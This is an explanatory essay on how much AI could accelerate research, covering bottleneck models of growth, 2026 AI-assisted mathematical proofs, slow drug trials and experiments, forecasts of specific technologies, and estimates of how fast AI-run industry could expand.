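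The result is very different once AI also takes over tasks that people do now. The table shows the results of Jones's formula, assuming machines do half of all research tasks at the start.

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Speed-up if machines become 100 times as productive | Speed-up if they become infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 6.8 | 9 |
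| 75% | 20 | 36 |
| 90% | 59 | 225 |
| 99% | 188 | 22,500 |

However brilliant AI is, it cannot make research ten times as fast until it takes over about 53% of human research tasks. Jones makes this point in response to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Beyond that point, the maximum speed-up rises steeply as AI takes over more tasks, increasing a hundredfold when AI goes from 90% of the tasks to 99%.

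These are the immediate speed-ups, before ideas become harder to find. To fit a century of progress into a decade with a β of 2.4, useful research must be ten times today's level at the start and about 200 times by the end. Even with infinitely productive machines, AI would have to do about 53% of today's human research tasks at the start of the decade and 89% at the end, which is demanding but well short of complete automation.

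The value of σ matters a great deal here, but the evidence for it is indirect. Jones relies on a 2019 study that he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor did of teams of scientists and inventors in hundreds of fields. They estimated how a team's success depends on its members' past success, and found the equivalent of a σ of about 0.5 in the median field. This estimate covers how well a strong colleague can make up for a weak one, not how well a computer can make up for a slow experiment.

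His other evidence comes from experience with computers. A computer can finish a large statistical calculation in a minute that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet progress in economics has not sped up nearly as much. As Charles Jones puts it, "we humans must still decide what matrix to invert". This makes it hard to believe that σ in economic research is 1 or more. It is weaker evidence about AI, because AI might also decide which matrix to invert.

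New tools can also create work for people. In a comment on the chapter, the economist Bronwyn Hall notes that computers transformed key tasks in particle physics, while people kept doing a large share of the important tasks. AI that produces thousands of plausible findings might likewise leave researchers to check them. Jones therefore thinks AI's ability to verify its own work could matter a lot.

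The share of research tasks that AI can do can be measured. Jones suggests using tests such as PaperBench, which divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 small tasks. The best AI system managed 21% of them in the original 2025 study, but that result is too old to describe current models. Repeating similar tests in other fields every year would show how quickly the share of tasks left to humans is shrinking.

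Jones adds that progress can face a "double bottleneck", in which weak links slow research in each field and the fields that advance slowly then hold back the economy. The second effect matters much less for when a particular technology arrives.

### When computing sets the pace

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), a chapter for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Pascual Restrepo works out what would happen if AI eventually took over every essential research task. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power. He also assumes that computing power keeps growing at a steady rate.

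People might continue to do some work that growth does not depend on, such as crafts or live performance. But an economy that kept growing would sooner or later have to automate everything essential, because a fixed number of people could not keep up with an expanding supply of computing. Computing power then replaces researchers in the idea production function, and in the long run

growth of technology = growth of computing / β

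This is the steady state of the semi-endogenous model with a λ of 1 and computers in place of people, so there is no singularity.

Technology could still advance very fast without a singularity. According to figures Restrepo cites, the world's computing power grew about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, a continuous rate of 26% a year. With a β of 2.4, that would make technology grow by about 11% a year, close to nine times the ordinary rate of 1.25%. If computing power grew 2.5-fold every year, as AI chip sales have recently, technology would grow by 38% a year, fast enough to fit a century of progress at the ordinary rate into a few years.

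Restrepo's model has no singularity because it assumes that the growth of computing is set in advance and that the efficiency of AI software approaches a final level. These assumptions exclude both the software feedback loop and the possibility that better technology makes computing grow faster. Restrepo accepts that growth would explode if the amount of computing did, and Erdil and Besiroglu's model allows for that. His chapter is more useful for showing what progress would depend on after full automation than for ruling out an explosion.

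Restrepo also gives a formula for the share of computing that a well-run economy would devote to science. With a β of 2.4, computing that grows 26% a year, a 2% discount rate and logarithmic utility (each doubling of consumption is worth the same), the long-run share is about 28%. The share should be larger at first if the economy starts with less knowledge than its computers could support. Companies may choose a much smaller share, because much of the benefit from research goes to other people.

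### How soon AI takes over the last tasks

Many of these disagreements depend on how long people will remain necessary for essential tasks. Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones and Tonetti's reasoning but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in their fastest scenario. Bayesian Investor argues that σ matters little once people are no longer the weak link, and that robots able to do general work as well as a typical person will arrive around the end of this decade. Bayesian Investor interprets Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario as placing that point in the 2040s or later. Energy and other physical limits would still constrain growth after that, but they could allow far faster growth than human labour does.

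In the model by Davidson and colleagues, bottlenecks also do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads fast enough. That might mean a pace like the one in the calculation for a century in a decade, where AI goes from doing 53% of human research tasks to 89% in ten years. It would have to take over about 14% of the remaining tasks each year, halving them every four and a half years. In Jones and Tonetti's figures for private business, the tasks left to people have halved about every 40 years.

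AI would therefore have to spread through research roughly nine times as fast as machines have spread through the economy. This seems quite plausible for tasks people do at a computer, because one new model can learn many of them at once and companies can install it everywhere within days. Earlier machines had to be invented, built and sold separately for each task. The historical rate is a better guide to physical work, though capable general-purpose robots would make it less reliable there too.

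The tasks that are hardest to automate in the economy may not be the hardest to automate in research. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people might keep doing for decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten classroom and rewiring a renovated building. Only the last has much to do with developing a new technology, because laboratories need wiring. AI could take over nearly all of research while many people still had jobs that it could not do. It could also replace most office workers while drug research still depended on technicians to look after laboratory mice.

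## Fields that need only thought and fields that wait for experiments

Robots could replace the technicians who look after laboratory mice, but a mouse would still take two or three years to grow old, and anyone testing whether a drug lengthens its life would have to wait. Mathematicians don't have to wait for experiments, so an average speed-up for all research can be badly misleading. Suppose AI made mathematics 100 times as fast and drug development 1.7 times as fast, an average of about 51. A drug that normally takes 13.5 years to develop would still take about eight years, but applying the average would give an estimate of about three months.

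Many things besides a lack of thinking can slow research. Biologists who study a rare disease may lack data, because few people have it. Particle physicists need instruments, and the Large Hadron Collider took ten years to build. Ecologists wait for forests to grow, and doctors need permission to try a treatment on patients. AI could help with all of these indirectly, for instance by designing a cheaper instrument, but somebody would still have to build it.

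### Mathematics

Mathematics and theoretical computer science need almost nothing but thought, and in 2026 they sped up more visibly than any other field. Several of the year's main results come with code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules.

In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved on paper in the 1990s. Dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had begun a similar project in 2024 with five years of funding, and hoped to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s in that time. However, the agents were translating a known proof and did not have to discover one.

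Proving the Riemann hypothesis did require a discovery. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies the tightest possible limits on how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean code that he had found with the company's AI system, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after several independent programs had checked it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Alpöge's timeline, which starts with an OpenAI result on 6 October and ends less than six weeks later, on 16 November.

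Four days after Alpöge's release, OpenAI published a 111-page paper that settled how fast anyone can multiply two large matrices, or tables of numbers. The school method takes about n³ steps for tables with n rows and n columns. In October, OpenAI had published a method that takes about n^2.25 steps, and Shpilka (2026) soon provided an explicit algorithm for it in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. The new paper proves that 2.25 is the lowest possible exponent. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that this refutes an old conjecture that the exponent could come as close to 2 as anyone liked, which would have made multiplying two large tables hardly more work than copying them. Doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8 under OpenAI's method, compared with 8 under the school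 method and 4 under the conjecture.

In six papers dated 4 December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers construct "exotic" spheres, which can be stretched and bent into the ordinary four-dimensional sphere, but never smoothly. The proof checker Lean accepted the proof for one such sphere, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). OpenAI also argues that there are infinitely many. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, notes that OpenAI gives two proofs, and that the one Lean has not yet checked uses tools that Morrison and two colleagues had developed, so the AI still built on years of human work.

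These results came much sooner than people expected. As recently as July, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and just before Alpöge's announcement they expected one in about 2035. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that a proof would come around 2050. About half of new mathematics papers now disclose some use of AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, and the share that used it is probably much higher, because some authors don't disclose it.

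### What the proofs show about other fields

The proofs make it hard to argue that AI can only rearrange what people already know, but they don't show that AI can work without people. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a contrast between Alpöge's months of expert guidance and the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of which took a single prompt.

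Whether the ability carries over to other fields depends partly on how researchers check their answers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the methods should work for "anything you can definitely test". He may be right, but tests differ enormously in how long they take and how many researchers can run. Lean can check a short argument in seconds, so an AI system can try many arguments and learn from the failures. A clinical trial also gives a fairly definite answer, but it takes years, and researchers can run far fewer of them.

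Many research questions have no definite test. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Williams raises the possibility that AI will solve the hardest problems in mathematics while still struggling to plan a wedding.

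Proving a theorem also doesn't by itself produce a technology. The exponent of 9/4 describes how the amount of computation grows for very large matrices, and earlier methods with low exponents were too cumbersome for any real computer. A proof doesn't necessarily bring understanding either. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), nobody can yet explain Alpöge's argument from beginning to end, and a version in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. This is a problem for a mathematician who wants to use the method elsewhere, though not for an engineer who only needs to know that the theorem is true.

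The failed forecasts matter more for other technologies. The events of 2026 are a good reason to be less sure that a technology will take decades if the expected delay is due to nobody having worked out the theory. But proofs in number theory are no reason to expect a technology sooner when it depends on a trial that has to follow patients for twenty years.

### Medicine

Drug developers usually start with a target, a molecule in the body that they want to block or activate. *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), by Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly, gives typical figures for the steps that follow.

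| Stage | Usual time | Share of projects that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Find a molecule that acts on the target | 1 year | 80% |
| Turn it into a promising compound | 1.5 years | 75% |
| Refine the compound | 2 years | 85% |
| Test safety in the laboratory and in animals | 1 year | 69% |
| Phase I trial (mainly safety, in a few people) | 1.5 years | 54% |
| Phase II trial (first real test of whether it works) | 2.5 years | 34% |
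| Phase III trial (large-scale confirmation) | 2.5 years | 70% |
| Regulator's review and launch | 1.5 years | 91% |

Developing a drug takes 13.5 years in total, including 5.5 years before any person takes it. Only about 12% of drugs that enter phase I reach the market.

AI has mainly shortened the first three stages. Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, took about 18 months to get from the search for a target to a compound ready for safety testing, instead of the 4.5 years in the table. If every company managed this, the total would fall to 10.5 years. Even if AI cut the time before human trials to zero, development would still take eight years, which is only 1.7 times as fast.

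Insilico's compound, rentosertib, treats a disease that scars the lungs. In a phase II trial whose results appeared in June 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. On average, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but only 18 people received that dose.

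A psoriasis pill called zasocitinib has got further. In December 2025 the drug company Takeda announced that the pill had succeeded in two phase III trials. Its designers used machine learning alongside simulations of how molecules bind, so people can reasonably disagree about whether AI designed it. But in May 2025 Recursion gave up on REC-994, a drug it had found with AI to treat malformed blood vessels in the brain, because longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of benefit.

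*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 21 of 24 such drugs had succeeded in phase I, well above the usual rate, but only 4 of 10 in phase II, which is about average. With only ten drugs, the true phase II rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%. Still, the pattern makes sense. AI seems to help chemists make molecules that the body tolerates, but a drug often fails in phase II because its target turns out not to matter much for the disease. If both rates held up and success in later stages stayed the same, about 22% of drugs that enter trials would reach the market instead of 12%. The same number of trials would then yield nearly twice as many new drugs, but each trial would take as long as before.

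AI could also supply more drugs to test. If each drug had an independent 12% chance of success, testing twenty at once would give a 92% chance of at least one success. But the chances often aren't independent. If all twenty drugs depend on the same wrong theory of a disease, they will probably all fail.

### Amodei's compressed century

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, predicts that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He asks how much added intelligence would help with a given task, and lists five things that can stop it from helping: the speed at which cells and animals grow, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and habits that people won't change, and the laws of physics.

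Much of his reasoning resembles Amdahl's law, with unavoidable waiting in place of the steps that must run in sequence. Suppose a treatment needs 40 years of thinking and five years of such waiting. If AI thinks ten times as fast, the treatment takes nine years instead of 45. If it thinks a hundred times as fast, the treatment takes 5.4 years, and further intelligence can save at most another five months. Amodei's explanation of his own numbers is similar. He is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in five to ten, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one, because experiments have to be repeated a minimum number of times, and each takes a while.

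He also argues that the avoidable part is large. He thinks that roughly one major discovery a year drives most of the progress in biology, and that the same few people often make several of them, which suggests that ability matters a great deal. For example, better researchers might have realised sooner that they could use CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, to edit genes. Biologists had known about CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise this.

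CRISPR's history can also be an argument against Amodei's forecast. Researchers showed in 2012 that CRISPR could cut DNA at chosen sites, and regulators first approved a treatment that uses it in late 2023. At that pace, even a discovery made at the start of Amodei's decade would not reach patients before the decade ended.

Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so doctors need many patients and a long time to see any effect. The leukaemia drug imatinib supports his argument. It blocks the single faulty protein that causes one form of the disease, and in the first trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients on an adequate dose. The first patient received it in 1998, and American regulators approved it in 2001. Scientists had first seen the damaged chromosome behind the disease in 1960, so understanding the disease took far longer than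 testing the drug.

The same reply partly works for Alzheimer's disease. Lecanemab slowed patients' decline by 27% in an 18-month trial. If patients decline steadily, a drug that stopped the disease completely would produce the same difference from placebo in 27% of the time, or about five months. A drug that prevents the disease would be harder to test quickly, because doctors would have to give healthy people either the drug or a placebo and wait for people in the placebo group to fall ill. That could take many years however good the drug was.

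Testing a drug for safety also takes time. Doctors have to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that occurs in one patient in a thousand. If the harm appears only after five years, they have to follow those people for five years, or regulators have to approve the drug without knowing about the harm.

Amodei's forecast is probably weakest for ageing. If a study of lifespan in mice takes three years, researchers can do only three in a row in a decade, compared with 33 in a century. They could run thousands at once, but studies run at the same time can't build on each other's results. So the forecast seems plausible for biological knowledge and for diseases with one clear cause, but much less so for treatments whose benefit takes decades to appear, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts that benefit.

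### Materials science, a case in between

New materials need experiments, but these are usually short and don't require human volunteers. In 2023 Google DeepMind used an AI system called GNoME to predict about 380,000 stable crystals that might be worth making. That year A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley where robots mix and heat powders around the clock, reported that in 17 days it had made 41 of the 58 compounds it attempted.

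At that rate, one such laboratory would need about 430 years to make everything on GNoME's list, and a thousand would need about five months. Unlike a lifespan study, this work can speed up enormously if somebody pays for enough robots.

However, robots can make a material faster than anyone can reliably identify it. Leeman and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper that A-Lab had not made any new materials. They thought its software had misread the X-ray patterns it used to identify the products, and that most of the supposed discoveries were versions of known compounds. If so, the laboratory needed better interpretation of its results as well as more speed, and AI might well provide that.

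Making a compound is also only the first step towards a useful product. A battery that takes two hours to charge and discharge needs 83 days to go through a thousand cycles. Researchers can test many batteries side by side, but each new design that depends on the results has to wait for the tests to finish.

### Ways around slow experiments

Battery research also offers some of the best evidence that AI can reduce this waiting. Severson and colleagues (2019) tested 124 batteries until they wore out, which took between 150 and 2,300 cycles. They then trained a model to predict a battery's life from its first hundred cycles, with an average error of about 9%. Attia and colleagues (2020) combined early predictions of this kind with software that chose which charging methods to test next. They searched 224 ways of charging a battery quickly and found good ones in 16 days, and they estimated that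 testing every option to the end would have taken more than 500 days.

Combining simulation with well-chosen experiments made the work about thirty times faster, even though the chemistry itself did not speed up. But the prediction depended on data from batteries that researchers had already worn out, and a battery with different chemistry might fail differently. Researchers would then need new long tests before they could trust the prediction.

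AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, also depends on earlier experiments. It learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century. Nobody has a comparable record of what new molecules do in the human body, so simulating a clinical trial is much further off than simulating a protein. Researchers also run trials to find unexpected effects, and a simulator helps least with those.

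Some of the missing knowledge may already be in old data. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel et al., 2024) found that a drug is 2.6 times as likely to get from phase I to approval if human genetics supports the link between its target and the disease. People who carry a particular gene variant have in effect been in an experiment all their lives, and a computer can analyse the result in an afternoon. AI could search genetic and medical records for many more such links. This would spare patients and companies many failed trials, though the remaining drugs would still need to be tested in trials.

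Robots help with experiments mostly by working longer hours. A machine that runs all week works 168 hours, about four times a person's 40, and a company can buy more machines. But robots do not make cells divide faster. Human cells in a dish typically take about a day to divide, so an experiment that needs thirty divisions takes about a month whether a person or a robot runs it.

All four methods reduce the number of slow experiments more than they shorten each one, so they could bring large gains in a field like battery research, where researchers mostly need to search many options. They would help less where one long observation is essential, as in a trial of a drug to prevent dementia.

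### Regulators and institutions

Kapoor and colleagues think AI's effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly. But they criticise the assumption that superintelligence would remove every obstacle, which they attribute to many heads of AI companies, and they cite Amodei's prediction of a compressed century as their example. This is a little unfair to Amodei, who lists human constraints himself. They disagree with him mainly about how quickly those constraints would give way.

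Kapoor and colleagues use a debate about medicine to explain their position. One side claims that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and the other replies that clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues accept the reply but object that people usually stop there. They want to ask whether trials could become faster, for example by doing some of the testing on computers or by redesigning the institutions that regulate drugs.

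Governments have begun to change some of the rules. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a plan to phase out required animal tests for some types of drug. Two months later it offered selected companies a review in one or two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. But in the typical figures for drug development, eight years remain once AI has done all the early work, and abolishing review and launch would remove only 1.5 of them, leaving 6.5 years of trials.

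Institutional delays also account for part of those 6.5 years. Companies have to negotiate with hospitals, wait for ethics committees and find enough patients, and between phases they often stop to decide whether to pay for the next one. The Covid vaccine trials showed how much of this delay a government can remove when it pays in advance and treats the matter as urgent. It is less clear that governments would do the same for thousands of drugs at once, since the number of hospitals and willing patients is limited.

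Much of the wider argument is about adoption, which does not affect when a technology first exists. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people start using AI in safety-critical areas decades after it becomes possible.

A slow organisation delays invention as well as adoption if it is part of the research process. For example, a university may take most of a year to decide on grant applications, or a laboratory may refuse to let software order chemicals. Mathematicians could avoid nearly all of these delays in 2026, because Alpöge could publish his proof on his own website and volunteers could check it within a day. Someone with an equally good idea for a drug would still need a hospital's consent before the first patient could take it.

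## Estimating when a particular technology would arrive

Even if we could reliably forecast that a century of progress would happen in a decade, we could not predict when molecular manufacturing would arrive, because nobody knows whether a century of ordinary progress would be enough to develop it. Epoch AI made this argument in July 2026 against a much more specific forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who thinks a vast population of superhuman AI agents would "likely develop truly sci-fi technologies" within a year or two, such as near-light-speed spacecraft and molecular nanotechnology.

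In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, Cotra and Piper argue that a company whose AI could fully replace its staff could multiply its workforce 100,000 times, and that these AI researchers might produce vastly superhuman systems in under a year. Their argument covers how capable the developers would be, but not how many experiments a spacecraft needs. In a 2026 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan...*, Cotra sees a pretty good chance of 10,000 years' worth of progress by 2050, which could leave two decades for experiments.

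*The future will be weirder than that* estimates that superhuman AI with a hundredfold speed-up could develop molecular nanotechnology and self-replicating space probes in about five years. This figure comes from guessing that people would develop both within another 500 years, then dividing by 100. The division is valid only if everything speeds up a hundredfold. If 10 of the 500 years were needed for tests that can't be sped up, the total would be about 15 years.

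### Epoch AI's method

Epoch AI wants researchers to make a separate estimate for each technology, in three steps. First, they would define the technology precisely. For example, a self-replicating interstellar probe could be defined as a machine that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onward at a large fraction of the speed of light. Second, they would fix their assumptions about the AI: how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they control. They could assume, for instance, AI that can replace any remote worker and runs on a single H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Third, they would estimate the time or resources this AI would need to produce a working version.

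Epoch AI argues that people can estimate when a technology would arrive even if nobody can model a superintelligence. If a billion AI systems as good as the best human experts could develop nanotechnology in a few years, then a billion smarter ones could too. If the expert-level systems failed, a superintelligence might still succeed, but people would at least learn which further abilities their disagreement depends on.

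The method builds on exploratory engineering, which uses known physics to work out whether a future machine could function. Epoch AI's best example is the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who published an equation for rocket motion in 1903:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

A rocket needs about 11.2 km/s to escape the Earth. Liquid hydrogen and oxygen give an exhaust speed of roughly 4.5 km/s, so the rocket has to start out about 12 times as heavy as the part that escapes. Gunpowder gives about 1 km/s, which raises the ratio to more than 70,000. Air resistance and the pull of gravity during the climb increase both ratios. Tsiolkovsky concluded that liquid fuels could power such a rocket and gunpowder could not, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Arthur C. Clarke was about 19 years early with the idea that three satellites in fixed positions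 above the equator could relay radio, television and telephone calls to nearly the whole world.

Epoch AI admits that it picked these successes to make its point, and that the record might look far worse if all the failed attempts were known. The examples also don't show how to predict when a technology will arrive. Tsiolkovsky's equation would have been just as correct if the first rocket had taken another 200 years. Epoch AI partly acknowledges this by describing the task as finding a plausible route to a technology more than predicting when it will exist. Estimating a date also requires a list of the remaining work and the time each part takes.

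### Why more researchers stop helping

Suppose a technology needs a million researcher-years of thinking and eight successive rounds of tests. Each round takes six months, and its result determines what to test next. If the thinking divides perfectly among N researchers and takes place between the tests, then

years needed = 1,000,000 / N + 8 × 0.5

| Researchers | Years needed |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 104 |
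| 100,000 | 14 |
| 1 million | 5 |
| 10 million | 4.1 |
| 1 billion | 4.0 |

Going from 10,000 researchers to a million saves 99 years, while going from a million to a billion saves less than a year. The technology takes at least four years, however many AI researchers there are.

Changing the tests can shorten the minimum time. If a better instrument cuts each round to two months, the minimum falls to 16 months. If an accurate simulation instead replaces five of the eight rounds, it falls to 18 months. People might also finish some rounds before advanced AI arrives.

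Building more prototypes at once could also shorten development. Suppose a technology needs eight rounds of prototyping, each taking six months and choosing among ten designs. Doing the rounds one at a time takes four years and 80 prototypes. Testing every combination of two rounds at once would take two years and 400 prototypes, 100 for each pair of rounds. Testing every combination of all eight rounds at once would take six months and 100 million prototypes. Building that many is conceivable for a small battery but not for a particle accelerator.

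If each round of testing has a one-in-three chance of failing and needing a repeat, the expected number of rounds rises from eight to twelve, and the expected minimum time from four years to six. Cotra's forecast of a year or two therefore holds only if a technology needs few slow tests in sequence, or if AI finds ways around most of them.

### How fast factories could multiply

Somebody would have to manufacture all those prototypes and instruments. Epoch AI could think of only one public example of its method, which comes from Damon Binder's study of this problem, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, argues that human labour has always limited physical production, because factories can make more machines but not more workers. Once robots can do the work, the limit is how fast the machines can make more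 machines.

A single industry shows how the calculation works. If labour is free and the industry reinvests everything it makes, then

growth rate = (output − materials used up − replacement of worn-out equipment) / equipment

A hypothetical group of factories has $80 million of equipment and makes $100 million of machinery a year. It uses up $40 million of that output as materials and needs $8 million to replace worn-out machines. That leaves $52 million for new equipment, so the group can grow by 52/80, or 65%, a year and double in about 13 months.

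The first part of Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* does this for 398 sectors of the American economy. It uses government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Steel mills need machinery and machine makers need steel, so the calculation must find the mix of industries in which all of them can grow at the same rate. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest such rate. Binder assumes 2017 production methods and no new technology except what is needed to replace workers.

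If labour is free and factories run for the same hours as now, the maximum growth rate is 0.61 a year, which doubles output in 1.1 years. The table shows the doubling time in years as Binder adds complications one at a time.

| Added to the calculation | Present working hours | Round-the-clock shifts, with stops for maintenance | No stops at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
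| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Dearer minerals and a switch from fossil fuels | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Part of output goes to consumers | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The cost of robots makes little difference because they would pay for themselves quickly. A $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labour day and night does about $260,000 worth of work a year, so it earns back its cost in six weeks. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, output would double in about two years at present working hours.

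Today's economy cannot immediately grow at these rates, because it makes too few of the goods that expansion requires. Machinery is about 1% of American output and would have to be about 17%. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that energy production, the slowest of the critical sectors to expand, would take roughly four years to double and about two more to double again. Cotra's year or two would end before the first doubling, so AI would have to develop its first new technologies largely with existing power stations. Production of machinery and metals could double within months, which would help a project that needed a lot of special equipment.

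Binder also considers what would happen if people still had to do one task in every 20. Workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. This reply is reasonable if anyone can learn the remaining task, but less convincing if the task is to repair the machines that make computer chips.

### Solar power that doubles in weeks

The calculation for 398 sectors holds technology fixed. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder asks how fast solar power could grow with better designs, allowing for decades of engineering advances. A solar farm today takes about a year to produce as much energy as its construction used, mostly because manufacturers build panels to last 25 years outdoors. Binder's design is a plastic film, similar to the sheeting farmers spread over fields, that needs to last only a year.

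One square metre of this film weighs about 100 grams and takes about 4.1 megajoules to make. A sunny site gets 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day and night. The film turns a quarter of that into electricity and loses a fifth of the electricity to dust, heat and wiring, which leaves 40 watts. At that rate, it produces as much energy as it took to make in about 28 hours.

Cables, converters, batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line raise the payback time to about ten days. Once Binder includes the factories and the delays between steps, the system could double in 16 days. Other versions double in 9 to 23 days.

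Parts of the design are unproven. For instance, a catalyst in the batteries has to work for a year, but researchers have shown only that it lasts hundreds of hours. Faster growth in energy alone would also not be enough for the whole economy to double in weeks. Binder finds that if every other industry kept its present methods, completely free energy would cut the shortest possible doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

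### Three stages of industrial expansion

Binder's figure of about a year is close to a 2025 estimate by Davidson and Hadshar, who divide the industrial expansion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, perhaps through phones with cameras that show it what each person is doing. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better instructions would double output per worker, better-run companies would triple it, and office workers moving to manual jobs would double the manual workforce. Together these changes could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years.

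Robots then replace the human workers and build more robots, at first doubling in number about once a year. In the last stage, nanotechnology allows tiny machines to copy themselves in days or weeks. Part of the evidence for that speed comes from biology, where fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Epoch AI considers such comparisons weak evidence about what AI could build.

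Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, and the first takes a year, then the first three take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and so on. After a little under six years, the number of robots would be doubling every 11 days and would be 33,000 times what it was at the start. This calculation assumes that the learning trend holds throughout that growth. It also assumes that steady improvement in ordinary robots eventually leads to nanotechnology, so it cannot be used to estimate when, or whether, anyone would invent nanotechnology.

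### Possible growth and likely growth

A forum post sharing Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, objects that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little idea how likely it is. The objection seems right about the input-output tables, which give the fastest growth that present methods allow. A real economy could grow more slowly for many reasons. In Binder's fastest transition, for example, the economy reinvests almost 90% of its output by the fourth year, while people's consumption stays at today's level.

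Binder argues that such rapid growth is likely because countries compete. If one country banned the robots and another did not, the second would soon have a far larger industrial base, and Binder thinks some government would eventually allow them. He also shows that an economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months. The argument about competition is plausible, but it is a judgement about politics, and the tables do not make it more certain.

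A slower industrial expansion might not delay new technologies much. Building a few thousand microscopes takes very little of the world's industry, whereas taking a planet apart would require industry to double many times.

### Molecular manufacturing

Living cells already build things molecule by molecule. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, follows genetic instructions to link amino acids in the right order, and in bacteria it can add up to about 20 a second. In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler proposed rigid machines that would press reactive molecules into place and could build a far wider range of structures than ribosomes can, including more machines. Nobody has built such a machine, though physicists can move single atoms, and in 1989 two of them at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms.

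The chemist Richard Smalley thought nobody would ever build the molecular assemblers that Eric Drexler had proposed, which would put things together atom by atom. He argued that robot fingers made of atoms would be too thick and would stick to whatever they picked up. Drexler replied that his machines, like ribosomes, would not need fingers. In 2006 a panel of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or how accurately such systems might work, and called for experiments.

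Molecular manufacturing as Drexler imagined it may therefore be impossible, even if more limited versions work, and a forecast has to allow for this. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that it is impossible, and a 50% chance that it will arrive within five years if it is possible, should give it only a 30% chance overall of arriving by then.

The missing steps are developing chemical tools that place atoms reliably, finding a way to assemble the resulting parts, and building a first machine that can make another. The last step matters most. A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms, and one tool placing a million atoms a second would need more than a trillion years to make it. But if the tools could copy themselves once a day, after 49 days there would be enough to make a kilogram daily.

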